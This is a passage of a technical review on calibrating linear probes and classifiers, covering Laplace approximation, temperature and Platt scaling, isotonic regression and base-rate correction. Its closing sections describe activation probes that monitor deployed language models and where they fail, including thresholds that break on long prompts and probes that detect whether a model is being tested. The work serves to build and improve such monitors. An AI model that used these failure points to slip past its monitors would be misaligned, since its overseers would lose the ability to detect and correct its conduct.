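Schwalbe and colleagues describe the improvements from calibration as small but consistent. This is true of the AUROC, which never fell, but F1 fell in several rows. For EfficientDet, replacing Boolean logic with fuzzy logic raised the AUROC by about 0.02, while calibrating the scores raised it by 0.005 to 0.007. Tuning the threshold had by far the largest effect on F1. The last column uses whichever threshold worked best on the test images, so a threshold chosen in advance would do slightly worse.

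Even the best F1 scores are close to what a monitor would get by flagging every image. Schwalbe and colleagues report that 27.7% of the images were faulty, so such a monitor would have a precision of 0.277, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.43. The best monitor for Mask R-CNN reached 0.47.

The 27.7% share of faulty images appears to apply only to Mask R-CNN. The paper also reports F10, a version of F1 that treats recall as ten times as important as precision. If 27.7% of images are faulty, raising an alarm on every image gives an F10 of 0.975, which equals the best F10 for all six Mask R-CNN variants. For EfficientDet, the best F10 is 0.993 throughout. If that value also came from raising an alarm on every image, about 58% of the images were faulty for this detector, and the same strategy would have an F1 of about 0.74, compared with 0.755 for the best tuned monitor.

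The rise in F1 from 0.557 to 0.592 is therefore weak evidence of better error detection. At a threshold of 0.5 the monitor raised too few alarms, so adding more could increase F1 even if they were no more accurate. The monitor is more useful at a high threshold. For EfficientDet, it could find at least 10% of the faulty images with at least 95% of its alarms correct. F0.1, which favours precision, hardly changed with Laplace there, going from 0.895 to 0.899 in Łukasiewicz logic and from 0.897 to 0.896 in product logic.

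Other results in the paper suggest that Laplace increased the number of alarms. In preliminary tests on single pixels, it lowered precision and raised recall, leaving F1 about the same. Laplace also lowered the rule's average truth. For EfficientDet in product logic, this average fell from 0.982 to 0.977, so the average violation rose from 0.018 to 0.023. Laplace didn't change the person scores, so the body-part scores must have risen at pixels where the detector found no person.

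Laplace is expected to cause such a rise for a rare concept. When several parts are joined with OR, the higher scores can together push a pixel over the threshold. For example, three body-part scores of 0.20 give 0.49 in product logic, but three scores of 0.22 give 0.53. If a program first rounds each score at 0.5, the result stays the same, which fits the small effect of Laplace on the Boolean monitor.

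The violation rose by more than a quarter, far more than the correction calculated above for a model with 257 weights would explain. Dividing logits by 1.0008 would raise a score of 0.01 by less than half a percent of its value. The larger rise may have come from higher variance on images without people, which the concept models never saw in training, or from a prior precision fitted in the second stage. The paper gives the concept models' calibration error only for Mask R-CNN, so we can't tell whether Laplace made the EfficientDet scores more accurate or just higher.

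The person scores were a larger source of error. Their ECE was 0.044 for Mask R-CNN and 0.071 for EfficientDet, compared with 0.001 for the BCE concept models on Mask R-CNN. These values aren't strictly comparable, because the person scores come from different images and a more common class. Still, a rule that compares body parts with persons needs calibrated scores for both, and the experiment corrected only the body-part scores.

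Schwalbe and colleagues also tried the reverse rule, "A person should have a body part", to find boxes the detector had drawn where there was no person. They report this test only with the Laplace approximation, so it can't show whether calibration helped.

### Image classifiers and unfamiliar images

In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation on full image classifiers, applying it only to the last layer. That layer resembles a linear probe on the network's final features, except that those features were trained for the same task. They compared this method with ordinary training and with four methods that average over weights and take more compute.

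On ordinary test images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), Laplace with the library's default settings had the lowest ECE of all the methods. It kept the original network's accuracy, while two of the other Bayesian methods lost some. On rotated digits and distorted photographs, all the Bayesian methods were clearly better calibrated than the original network.

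The best method on altered images was another version of Laplace, with a full covariance matrix and a different estimate of the curvature. It was slightly worse calibrated than the default on ordinary images. The stronger correction helped where the network was badly overconfident and did some harm where it was not. Someone who tunes a probe only on familiar data will therefore tend to choose too weak a correction for unfamiliar data.

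They also gave the CIFAR-10 networks images from other collections, such as house numbers. In the table, the AUROC is the chance that a network is less confident about a random unfamiliar image than about a random image from the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, default settings | 69.0% | 0.922 |
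| Laplace, full covariance | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Variational Bayes | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 0.940 |

Variational Bayes learns a bell curve over the weights during training, and an ensemble averages the scores of several separately trained networks. Lower confidence on the unfamiliar images is an improvement, because many of them belong to none of the ten classes. Laplace lowered confidence but barely changed the AUROC, so the networks got little better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. An alarm with a tuned threshold would therefore gain almost nothing, but a system that treats the score as a probability would make fewer confident mistakes. The ensemble lowered confidence less than full-covariance Laplace but separated the familiar and unfamiliar images better.

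The same pattern appeared on MNIST. Mean confidence on unfamiliar images fell from 75.0% to 67.5% with default Laplace and to 56.1% with the full covariance, while the AUROC stayed at about 0.96.

A smaller comparison on pictures of clothes suggests that the form of the covariance matters for recognising unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.832 with only the diagonal, 0.836 with Kronecker factoring and 0.876 with the full matrix, while accuracy was about 90% with all three. The experiment treated all layers of a small network as uncertain, so these numbers don't carry over to probes, but they are consistent with the earlier example in which the diagonal missed an unusual combination of two activations.

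### Realistic shifts in the data

The tests on WILDS, a benchmark of real changes between training and use, are closer to what a probe user faces. Daxberger and colleagues applied last-layer Laplace to five existing sets of models. Two of the tasks have yes/no answers. In one, the model predicts whether a tissue image shows a tumour, and the test includes new hospitals. In the other, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the comments mention different groups of people. For both, they used the full covariance of the last layer.

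The Laplace approximation was significantly better calibrated than the original models and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. The ensembles combined published models trained in different ways, so differences in accuracy also affect the comparison with them.

Temperature scaling is the more informative comparison for a probe. Both methods tuned a single number on the same labelled validation data, the temperature for temperature scaling and the prior precision for Laplace. Laplace can also adjust the confidence of each prediction according to that input's variance, which a single temperature cannot do. If these variances were very informative, Laplace should have been clearly better on the shifted data. It was instead "competitive", which suggests that much of its benefit came from reducing confidence overall.

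This fits the suspicion about the Dice concept models. When the strength of a Laplace correction is fitted on the labels, an improvement over uncorrected scores doesn't show that the weight uncertainty itself helped. The fair comparison is with a simple correction fitted on the same labels.

Laplace did have a clear advantage in memory and running time. On CIFAR-10, it increased the memory needed from 11 to 12 megabytes and added almost nothing to the running time, while an ensemble of five networks needed 55 megabytes. This advantage largely disappears for a linear probe, since even an ensemble of probes is small compared with the network that supplies the activations.

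### Fine-tuned language models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied a Laplace approximation to LLaMA-2 7B after fine-tuning it on six sets of multiple-choice or true/false questions. The fine-tuning trained millions of weights, many more than a small concept model has, but most of the sets have fewer than 10,000 training examples.

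The researchers used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, so they trained about 6 million weights instead of 7 billion. After standard fine-tuning, they estimated the uncertainty of these weights with Kronecker factoring. A factor for a typical layer would have had 4,096 by 4,096 entries, which was too large, so they stored compressed versions of the factors. They chose the prior precision by marginal likelihood on the training data.

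Yang and colleagues report that the Laplace approximation gave considerably better calibration than standard fine-tuning, both on the tasks used for training and on other data. They measured calibration after every 1,000 training steps and concluded that Laplace would probably help even if one stopped training at the best moment. Early stopping is an easy remedy for overconfidence, so comparing Laplace only with an overtrained model would unfairly favour Laplace.

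The LoRA results differ from those for the BCE concept models because there is less data relative to the number of weights. The labels are too few to determine most combinations of the LoRA weights. The same is true of a linear probe with 5,000 weights trained on a few hundred statements, but not of a concept model with 257 weights trained on thousands of images.

The result is still not enough to predict how much a Laplace approximation will help a probe. LoRA changes layers throughout the network, so Yang and colleagues average over different internal representations as well as different final scores, whereas a probe's activations stay fixed. They also tested applying the approximation only to the LoRA weights in the output layer, which is closer to a probe but still starts from a network fine-tuned for the task.

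Yang and colleagues also found the probit formula considerably worse than drawing samples, and suspect this is because it ignores the covariance between the outputs. A yes/no probe with a single logit wouldn't have this problem, since it has only one output. Daxberger and colleagues generally prefer the formula, but they drew 10,000 samples in their WILDS experiments.

### Other Bayesian methods for probes

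The ensembles that did well on images don't transfer directly to linear probes. Averaging five deep networks helps because training from different random starting values gives them different weights. Penalised BCE for a linear probe has only one minimum, so five complete training runs on the same data would produce the same probe five times. Training each probe on its own bootstrap sample of whole images or whole facts can provide useful variety. This also accounts for dependence between related cases, which the standard Laplace formula leaves out, but it requires refitting the probe many times.

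Yang and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions, each made with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off. They used ten predictions and had trained with a dropout rate of 10%. In a linear probe, this method would delete random activations. The spread of the scores would then depend on the chosen dropout rate and need not shrink as the training set grows, so it isn't a direct measure of estimation error.

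A Gaussian process is a more flexible alternative that models the logits of all inputs directly with a joint Gaussian distribution, rather than starting from weights. A linear probe with a Gaussian prior on its weights is a special case, in which the prior covariance of two logits is the dot product of their activation vectors divided by τ. Daxberger and colleagues note that Laplace approximations are also widely used to fit Gaussian-process classifiers.

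Replacing the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance makes the probe nonlinear. For activations far from all training cases, its logit returns to the prior mean, usually 0, so its score returns to 0.5. The linear probe's score in the earlier one-weight example approached 0.992 instead.

For a rare concept, a score of 0.5 on every unfamiliar pixel would be far too high. Setting the prior mean to the logit of the base rate makes the score fall back to a low value, although averaging over the prior variance still raises it. An exact Gaussian process is also difficult to compute with many training cases, because it needs a matrix with one row and one column per case. For 6.25 million image positions, the matrix would have about 39 trillion entries, so a pixel-wise model would need an approximation or a small sample of the positions.

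## Correcting scores with held-out data and for new conditions

A Laplace approximation uses the training data to estimate how uncertain a probe's weights are. A more direct approach is to compare the probe's scores with held-out labels and fit a formula that corrects the scores. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all do this without changing the probe. A more flexible formula can correct more kinds of error but needs more labels.

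### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T:

corrected score = sigmoid(z / T)

The fit takes four steps:

1. Run the finished probe on the calibration set and save the logit and the label of each case.
2. Compute the log loss of sigmoid(z / T) over this set for many values of T.
3. Keep the T with the lowest log loss.
4. Divide the logits of all later cases by this T, and measure the result on the test set.

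Suppose an overconfident probe outputs only two logits, 4 and −4, which correspond to scores of 0.982 and 0.018. The calibration set has 100 cases with each logit. The positives make up 80 of the high-scoring cases and 20 of the low-scoring ones. The best T is then 2.89, which changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.20.

A T above 1 corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 corrects underconfidence. The order of the scores stays the same, and so does every prediction at a threshold of 0.5. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* describes the method as "cheap but limited to a scalar transform". The limit matters when the errors at the two ends differ. If only 5 of the 100 low-scoring cases are positive, no single T can fix both scores:

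| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Original score | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Temperature scaling (T = 2.06) | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.05 |

After temperature scaling, 175 of the 200 predictions are correct. This 87.5% accuracy equals the predicted confidence, so the top-label ECE is zero. The binary ECE is still 0.075, so checking only the top-label ECE would miss the remaining miscalibration.

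Platt scaling adds an offset:

corrected score = sigmoid(a·z + b)

This is a logistic regression with the logit as its only input. The steps are the same, except that we search for the best pair of a and b. In the example, a = 0.54 and b = −0.78 correct both scores. The method can also undo class weighting. If the probe has reached the optimum of class-balanced BCE, the fit should give a slope near 1 and an offset near −log w.

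As in BCE training, fitting b matches the average score to the base rate of the calibration set. If people then use the probe on cases with a different base rate, they will have to correct the scores again.

Three practical errors are easy to make:

- Some software applies the formula to the score instead of the logit. This distorts even a perfectly calibrated probe, because no a and b make sigmoid(a·s + b) equal to s everywhere. It also treats scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 as nearly the same, although their logits differ by 4.6.
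- If one saves only rounded scores, all the extreme ones become exactly 0 or 1, and nobody can recover their logits.
- A negative slope reverses the order of the scores. It means that the probe ranks the calibration cases worse than chance, or that someone has swapped the labels.

A few hundred independent cases are usually enough to fit two numbers if both classes are well represented. The standard error of the offset is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum of s(1 − s) over the cases, where s is a case's score. For 100 cases with scores near 0.5, the standard error is 0.2, and an error of that size would move a score of 0.5 by about 0.05. For a rare concept, the sum is close to the number of positive cases. With 20 independent positives, the standard error is 0.22, so a corrected score of 0.002 is uncertain by about a fifth of its value, even if the calibration set has a million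 negatives.

Neither method can correct a curve with a different shape. In the earlier example with 5% wrong labels, the frequency of positive labels levels off at 95%. The Platt scaling formula always continues towards 1, so it cannot fit both the middle and the ends of the curve well.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression can learn any curve that never falls, including one that levels off at 95%. The usual algorithm works as follows:

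1. Sort the calibration cases by score, and treat each case as a block whose value is its label, 0 or 1.
2. If a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and give the merged block the average of all its labels.
3. Repeat this until the values never fall from one block to the next.
4. Give each new case the value of the block whose range contains its score.

For example, eight cases ordered from the lowest score to the highest might have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The second case has a higher label than the third, so they merge into a block with a value of 1/2. This is still higher than the fourth label, so the fourth case joins the block and its value falls to 1/3. The next three cases merge in the same way into a block with a value of 2/3. The final values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

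The example also shows the method's main weakness. The lowest and highest scores become exactly 0 and 1, each based on a single case. A new positive case with a corrected score of 0 has an infinite log loss, and a logical rule would treat both values as certain. One can limit the output to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, but the values in between are noisy too. If the true frequency is 0.5, the observed frequency in a block of 25 cases has a standard deviation of 0.1. As a rule of thumb, isotonic regression therefore needs a thousand or more independent cases.

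Isotonic regression can help a lot when there are enough labels. Yang and colleagues applied it to three language models' stated confidence in their own ability to answer a question. They obtained this confidence in two ways on seven sets of questions, and isotonic regression lowered the squared error in 41 of the 42 combinations. The largest improvement was for gpt-oss-20b on a set of hard factual questions, where the error fell from 0.600 to 0.024. Much of this gain may come from learning how rarely the model answers such questions correctly, which a constant score could also express.

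If the true curve falls somewhere, isotonic regression merges the scores where it falls. In the earlier example, 50% of the cases scored 0.6 are positive but only 40% of those scored 0.8. If both scores are equally common, isotonic regression changes both to 0.45. This is calibrated, because 45% of the merged group is positive, but it loses the difference between the two. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, would give 0.50 and 0.40, which also corrects the order. However, it needs enough cases in each bin to show that the fall is not just chance. A better remedy is to find out which cases cause the fall. If an arm model gives its highest scores to the limbs of puppets, for example, one can add pictures of puppets to its training data.

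All three methods use only the score, so they can't distinguish between cases with the same score. In the earlier example of a truth probe, 90% of the affirmative statements scored 0.7 were true, but only 50% of the negated ones were. Fixing this requires a separate correction for each group or a better probe.

### Keeping related cases together

The quality of a correction depends on the calibration set, and the most common way to spoil that set is to include copies of the training cases. Suppose that a probe outputs logits of 4 and −4 and is right about 98% of the time on paraphrases of its training statements, but only 80% of the time on new facts. If the calibration set consists of paraphrases, the best temperature is 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, whereas new facts would need a temperature of 2.89.

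To prevent this, researchers can randomly assign whole images or whole facts to the three sets, rather than single pixels or paraphrases. Video frames from the same clip should stay together, as should medical records from the same patient and the true and false versions of a statement. Researchers should then count the units with positive cases in each set, because a rare concept may appear in very few of them.

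The number of units also determines which correction can be fitted reliably. A calibration set of 50 photographs may have millions of pixels, but it is too small for isotonic regression if the errors within each photograph are closely related.

When labels are scarce, you can also use the training units for calibration. You divide them into five groups, train a probe on four of them, compute the logits of the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been held out once. Every unit then has logits from a probe that wasn't trained on it, and you can fit Platt scaling to all of them together. Finally, you train a probe on all five groups and apply the correction to its logits. This is an approximation, because the final probe has more training data than the five temporary ones and may produce logits on a different scale. The test units have to stay out of the whole procedure.

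### Medical statements in four styles

Nishant Mishra, Ameen Abu-Hanna and Iacer Calixto compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (September 2026). They took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of American medical exam questions, and paired each one once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 4,000 statements by rewriting every pair in four styles: textbook prose, plain language for patients, abbreviated clinical notes and casual internet language.

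Mishra and colleagues gave four language models with 2 to 8 billion weights each statement, together with a question asking whether the answer was medically correct. They trained penalised logistic regression probes on the activations at the last token of the question, using the textbook versions of 400 facts (800 examples). They kept the other 100 facts for calibration and testing, with all versions of a fact on the same side of the split.

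The probes ranked textbook statements reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.775, which fell by about 0.10 for the other styles. Both figures are probably a little too favourable, because the researchers picked the best layer using the test cases. Answer length also helped the probes, since correct answers tended to be longer. A classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements. On the original exam answers, where length was almost uninformative, the probes averaged 0.653.

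To test calibration, Mishra and colleagues fitted the corrections on half of the held-out facts and measured the ECE on the other half, using ten equal-width bins. The table gives averages over the four language models. The column of wrong predictions covers all held-out facts, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Style | Wrong predictions | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt | ECE after isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
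| Textbook | 30% | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 36% | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 43% | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 38% | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 37% | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

One would expect high raw errors like these when the training data are separable. The language models have between 2,304 and 4,096 activations per layer, so a linear boundary can almost certainly separate 800 examples. Training then pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, which moves the ECE towards the error rate. On all 200 held-out statements per style, the raw ECE averaged 0.29 and the error rate 0.37, so these probes were not far from the extreme where the two are equal.

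The corrected values call for more caution because each style has only about 100 test cases, from half of the 100 facts with two statements each. With that many cases, the noise floor is about 0.10 if the scores are evenly spread, so the 0.086 for textbook statements after Platt scaling is not evidence of remaining error. The values for the patient and casual styles are higher than chance would usually produce. However, averaging over the four language models removes little of the noise, because they all share the same 50 test facts.

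Mishra and colleagues point out that ECE stayed above the conventional limit of 0.05 for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, even after Platt scaling. With 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated probe would nearly always exceed that limit too. Their main finding doesn't depend on the limit, because a raw ECE of 0.341 is far too large to be due to chance.

They attribute the weaker results of isotonic regression to overfitting, which is plausible with about 100 calibration cases. But isotonic regression did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook statements and much worse on the other styles, and overfitting alone should have hurt the results on all four styles. Perhaps they learned the corrections on textbook statements and reused them for the other styles, but their description doesn't make clear whether they refitted the corrections for each style.

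Corrections of this kind cannot fix errors in which a probe scores a wrong answer above the correct one. For a question about p-values, the probe on Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the correct one 0.003. Platt scaling made the scores less extreme, at 0.795 and 0.249, but left them in the wrong order. The same probe gave a score of 0.000 to the correct statement that the drug bromocriptine was "not likely" to be causing a patient's symptoms. Low scores for correct statements that contain a negation were one of three patterns among its most confident errors.

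The probes also lost accuracy on other exam collections. AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. AUROC on MedMCQA was then between 0.52 and 0.60, barely better than guessing. Rewriting 100 of the MedMCQA questions in the format of MedQA made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers. Recalibrating a probe that can hardly tell true from false would move its scores close to the base rate, making them calibrated but nearly useless.

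### A text detector with almost no calibration error

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (August 2026) seems to contradict these results. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B to distinguish machine-written from human-written text. They measured the ECE on four collections (scientific papers, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news), with 1,500 training and 500 test texts for each. The ECE was between 0.005 and 0.010 when they averaged separate probes for each layer, and between 0.000 and 0.007 for a single probe that read all layers.

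The most likely explanation is that the task was much easier. The AUROC was at least 0.9998 on all four collections, so the probes made almost no mistakes. If a probe classifies 498 of 500 texts correctly and gives every text a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, its ECE is about 0.004 at most, even without any calibration. The same extreme scores would give an ECE of about 0.37 on the medical statements, where 37% of the predictions were wrong.

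Another difference is that Quaremba and colleagues reduced each layer's activations to 100 numbers before training, which leaves far fewer weights to fit. But the probe trained on all 32 layers still had 3,200 weights, more than twice the number of training texts, and its ECE was the lower of the two. So the number of weights can't be the main reason.

An ECE near zero on such data is very weak evidence that intermediate scores are calibrated. If hardly any texts score 0.7, there are too few to check whether 70% of them are machine-written. Quaremba and colleagues take the result as support for using the scores to estimate how heavily a machine has edited a text. The scores did correlate with the amount of editing, but they could do so without being calibrated.

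The result may also not carry over to harder conditions. When Quaremba and colleagues trained the layer-averaged probes on one of the four collections and tested them on another, the average AUROC fell to between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the test collection. They don't report the ECE for these transfers. They also don't state how many bins they used or how they converted the probes' output into probabilities.

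### Correcting for a new base rate

Both studies used test sets in which half of the cases were positive, which is rare in real applications. If machine-written texts make up 1% of a detector's inputs, its scores will be far too high, even if they were perfectly calibrated on the balanced data.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of positive cases in the population for which the scores are calibrated. The odds that a case with activations x is positive are then

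P(y = 1 | x) / P(y = 0 | x) = [P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right tells how much more common these activations are among positive cases than among negative ones. The second factor contains only the base rate. If the base rate changes to π′ and nothing else does, the first factor stays the same, and therefore

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

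On the logit scale, this adds the same number to every case:

new logit = old logit + log(π′ / (1 − π′)) − log(π / (1 − π))

Take a probe that is calibrated on balanced data and gives a case a score of 0.9. The old odds are 9 to 1. If only 1% of the new cases are positive, the second factor changes from 1 to 1/99, so the new odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11. The corrected score is 1/12, or about 0.083. Other scores change as follows:

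| Score on balanced data | Corrected score at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 0.083 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |

The formula is correct only if the old scores are calibrated, so one should fit Platt scaling on the balanced data before changing the base rate. If a probe gives 0.999 to cases that are positive only 90% of the time, the formula converts this to 0.91, when the correct value is 0.083. In the table, only balanced scores above 0.99 indicate that a case is probably positive, and a small calibration set has very few cases in that range.

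The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so positive cases must still look like the old positive cases, and negative cases like the old negative ones. In the full test set of Schwalbe and colleagues, for example, arms are rarer than in the images they used to test the arm model, but the background pixels also differ because many come from scenes without people. The formula would correct for the rarer arms but not for the different background.

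The new base rate is often uncertain. If one labels 1,000 random cases and finds ten positives, the true rate may lie between about 0.5% and 1.8%, and a balanced score of 0.9 then becomes a corrected score between 0.04 and 0.14. One can also estimate the rate without new labels by guessing a rate, correcting all the scores with it, using their average as the next guess, and repeating until the value settles. This works only if the old scores are calibrated and the strict assumption holds.

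One can test the assumption by labeling a sample of new cases and fitting Platt scaling to the corrected logits. If the assumption holds, the slope should be close to 1 and the offset close to 0. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample would have to be very large to contain enough positives. It is more efficient to label a larger share of the high-scoring cases and weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection.

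### When the inputs change too

In the medical experiment, the base rate was always 50%, but the same score still meant different things in different styles. For the probe on Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated correct from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook statements, 0.97 for the patient style, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. The logits shifted upwards in some styles and downwards in another. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one style doesn't transfer to another, although the ranking mostly does.

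The remedy depends on the AUROC in the new conditions. If it is still high, the probe ranks the cases well, and a new slope and offset, fitted separately for each style on a few hundred labelled cases, may be enough. If the AUROC has fallen sharply, as it did on MedMCQA, the probe needs training data from the new source. Training on a mixture of all four styles raised the AUROC by 0.061 on average on the three styles other than textbook, and lowered it by at most about 0.03 on textbook statements.

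When familiar inputs come in new proportions, for example more clinical notes and fewer textbook statements, one can reuse the old calibration set and give more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. This can't help with inputs unlike any in the old data.

Running a language model with a different batch size or numerical precision than when the probe was trained seems harmless. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 1,392 such changes, and the accuracy of probes that read the prompt never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. This result is about accuracy, but such small disturbances of the activations are unlikely to change calibration much either.

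A Laplace approximation can help when no labels from the new conditions exist, because it lowers confidence most for inputs whose activations are unlike those in training. But it can only move a score towards 0.5, so it couldn't repair the probe whose best threshold had shifted to 0.04. That repair requires adding the same number to every logit. In the tests on realistic shifts described earlier, it also didn't clearly improve on temperature scaling.

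If the base rate changes as well, the order of the two corrections matters. Suppose that a probe trained on balanced data gives an unfamiliar case a logit of 2.2, or a score of 0.9, with a logit variance of 5:

| Order | After the first correction | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, then base rate of 1% | 0.78 | 0.035 |
| Base rate of 1%, then Laplace | 0.083 | 0.20 |

The first order is correct because the averaged score of 0.78 is the probability of a positive in a balanced population, given the training data, and Bayes' rule applies to that probability. On balanced data, a completely unfamiliar case gets a score of 0.5, which means that the activations provide no evidence either way. The base-rate formula then turns this score into the base rate, 0.01. This order therefore keeps Laplace from raising nearly all the scores for rare concepts.

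### Probes that monitor language models

When probes monitor deployed language models, the inputs have usually changed and the base rates are usually unknown. Some recent work on these probes includes calibration, but decisions are usually based on ranking and on error rates at a threshold.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probe they chose had an average AUROC of 0.916 on six test sets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they tried as a monitor detected 55%.

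McKenzie and colleagues also drew reliability diagrams for three types of probe. Most points lie above the diagonal, so the scores were too low compared with the labels, which came from the language model GPT-4o. Calibration was particularly poor on two of the test sets. One has only 86 cases, and they think noise is the likely reason. On the other, which is about mental health, the probes also ranked the conversations worse than most of the language models did, which suggests a fault that rescaling the scores would not fix.

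These diagrams describe balanced test sets, and the proportion of high-stakes conversations would be different in real traffic. If 1% of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes, a 43% detection rate means 43 of them are flagged, and a 1% false-alarm rate means 99 harmless ones are flagged too. Only 30% of the alarms are then correct, compared with 98% on balanced data. Scores that were too low in the test could also be much too high in use. If 75% of the test conversations that scored 0.6 were high-stakes, the base-rate formula gives only 3% for conversations with the same score in this traffic.

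Even that formula would not be enough, because McKenzie and colleagues removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. Real traffic includes them, so the cases within each class differ from those in the test. A reliable correction requires fresh labels from that traffic. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the intended use to the training data improved the probe's AUROC.

Poor calibration also affected the design of McKenzie and colleagues' monitor. They wanted to send uncertain cases to a more expensive language model. A calibrated probe would score these cases near 0.5, but their probes were not well calibrated, so they sent the cases closest to the median score instead. This is reasonable when half of the cases are positive. If only 1% are, the median score is that of an ordinary harmless conversation, and the uncertain cases score much higher. McKenzie and colleagues say they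 wouldn't recommend this selection method for a deployed system.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and missed attacks on validation data. They then reported error using the same measure on test data, which they deliberately drew from a different distribution. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed for Gemini, its main language model.

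Such a system doesn't need calibrated scores, because it only checks whether a score is above or below a threshold. Their two-stage version doesn't need them either. It uses the probe's answer when the score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining cases to a language model. It sent about 8% of cases to the language model and made fewer errors than either classifier alone. But a fixed threshold is as vulnerable to changes in the inputs as a probability is, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

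Researchers also sometimes select a probe only by how well it ranks examples. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 probes for detecting whether a language model is in a test or in real use, and selects the best six by AUROC.

Calibrated scores would make it easier to adapt a monitor when the base rate changes, or when the operator revises how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed attack is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It is then worth raising an alarm when the probability of an attack is above 1/51, or about 2%. At a base rate of 1%, this corresponds to a score of 0.66 from a probe calibrated on balanced data. If attacks became ten times rarer, the operator could compute the new threshold, about 0.95, without collecting a new validation set. An operator who had tuned the threshold directly on the scores would have no such formula for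 updating it.

### Matching faults to remedies

Several faults often occur together, so it is best to fix the probe first, then fit a correction, and adjust the base rate last. Each check in the table needs labelled cases that were not used to fit the remedy.

| Fault | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform overconfidence | Temperature scaling | The log loss falls, and the points at both ends of the reliability diagram move to the diagonal |
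| Class weighting in training | Subtract log w from every logit, or use Platt scaling | On data with the original class frequencies, the mean score equals the share of positive cases, both overall and among high scores |
| Few training data | A stronger penalty or Laplace, then temperature or Platt scaling; no isotonic regression unless there are many calibration cases | The log loss falls on new units, and the ECE is close to the noise floor for their number |
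| New base rate | Add the change in the log odds of the base rate to every logit | In a labelled sample of new cases, Platt scaling of the corrected logits gives a slope near 1 and an offset near 0 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Labels from the new conditions: refit the slope and offset if the AUROC is still high, otherwise retrain; Laplace if there are no labels | AUROC, log loss and ECE are acceptable for each new kind of input separately |
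| Non-monotone curve | Add the misleading cases to the training data; failing that, histogram binning, or isotonic regression if losing some of the ranking is acceptable | The observed frequency no longer falls as the score rises, and the log loss is lower |
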